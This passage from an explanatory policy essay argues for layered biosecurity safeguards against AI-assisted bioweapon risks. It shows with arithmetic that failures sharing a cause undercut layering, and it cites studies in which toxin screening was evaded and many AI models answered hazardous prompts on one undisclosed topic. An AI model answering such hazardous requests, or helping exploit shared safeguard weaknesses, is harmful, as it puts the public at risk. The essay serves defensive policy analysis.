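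Sharing warning signs between organisations could reveal plans that none of them would notice alone. An AI company might see one odd question and a DNA supplier might see one odd order, and neither would have much reason to worry. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* lists this among the report's main findings, and adds that sharing these signs requires a central system that no single organisation can provide. Such a system would also collect a lot of information about innocent scientists.

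Simple arithmetic makes layers look extremely effective. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, the share of attempts that get past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

But safeguards often fail for the same reason. Suppose that in 5% of cases something defeats all three at once, and that they fail independently in the other 95%. The share that gets through is then

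0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.

That is about 51 times as many. Halving each safeguard's miss rate from 10% to 5% would only reduce the total from 5.1% to 5.0%. Adding a fourth safeguard that missed half of all attempts, for reasons unrelated to why the others fail, would reduce it to about 2.5%. So a mediocre safeguard of a different kind can stop more attempts than an excellent one that shares the others' weakness.

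Some existing safeguards share weaknesses. Wittmann and his colleagues got redesigned toxins past the screening at four companies, so a fifth company with similar software might have added little protection. In the BioTIER study, more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that each of the four strictest models wrongly answered were on the same topic, which the researchers kept secret. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. An attacker who discovered such a weakness would keep exploiting it, so the share of attempts that benefited from it could grow well beyond 5%.

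The strongest reason to combine safeguards that require different kinds of foresight is that one unforeseen capability might defeat several that require the same kind. A new AI model that designs unfamiliar proteins might defeat both a classifier and a DNA supplier's screening software, because the designers of both relied on past examples of danger. The model would not make an epidemic harder to detect in sewage unless someone used it to design a pathogen that the sampling missed.

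### Are broad safeguards too slow and expensive?

Critics can object that surveillance networks, vaccine programmes and universal DNA screening take years and cost far more than adding a rule to a classifier. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a government could spend heavily on a defence that arrives too late. RAND acknowledges that some of its measures will take years to build and test, and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

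It argues that slow measures need to start early, because governments that wait until the danger is undeniable will have to face it without the defences they could have been building. In the meantime, developers and suppliers can use faster measures, such as revised classifiers and updates to screening software, though these may need replacing often.

A safeguard's cost is easier to justify if it also protects against natural diseases. Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of a natural pandemic that would cost it £500 billion, and that a surveillance network would detect the outbreak early enough to prevent 3% of the losses. The network would save an average of £300 million a year. If it cost £200 million a year, it would be worth having even if nobody ever used AI to make a weapon.

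This argument doesn't justify every broad safeguard. Restrictions on models and data do nothing about natural pandemics, and they hinder scientists whose work might prevent one. It would make sense to demand stronger evidence of danger before restricting research than before monitoring sewage.

Governments also have to keep funding surveillance through long periods when it detects nothing unusual. A government that cuts the budget after ten quiet years would lose its protection against AI models that did not exist when the network began.
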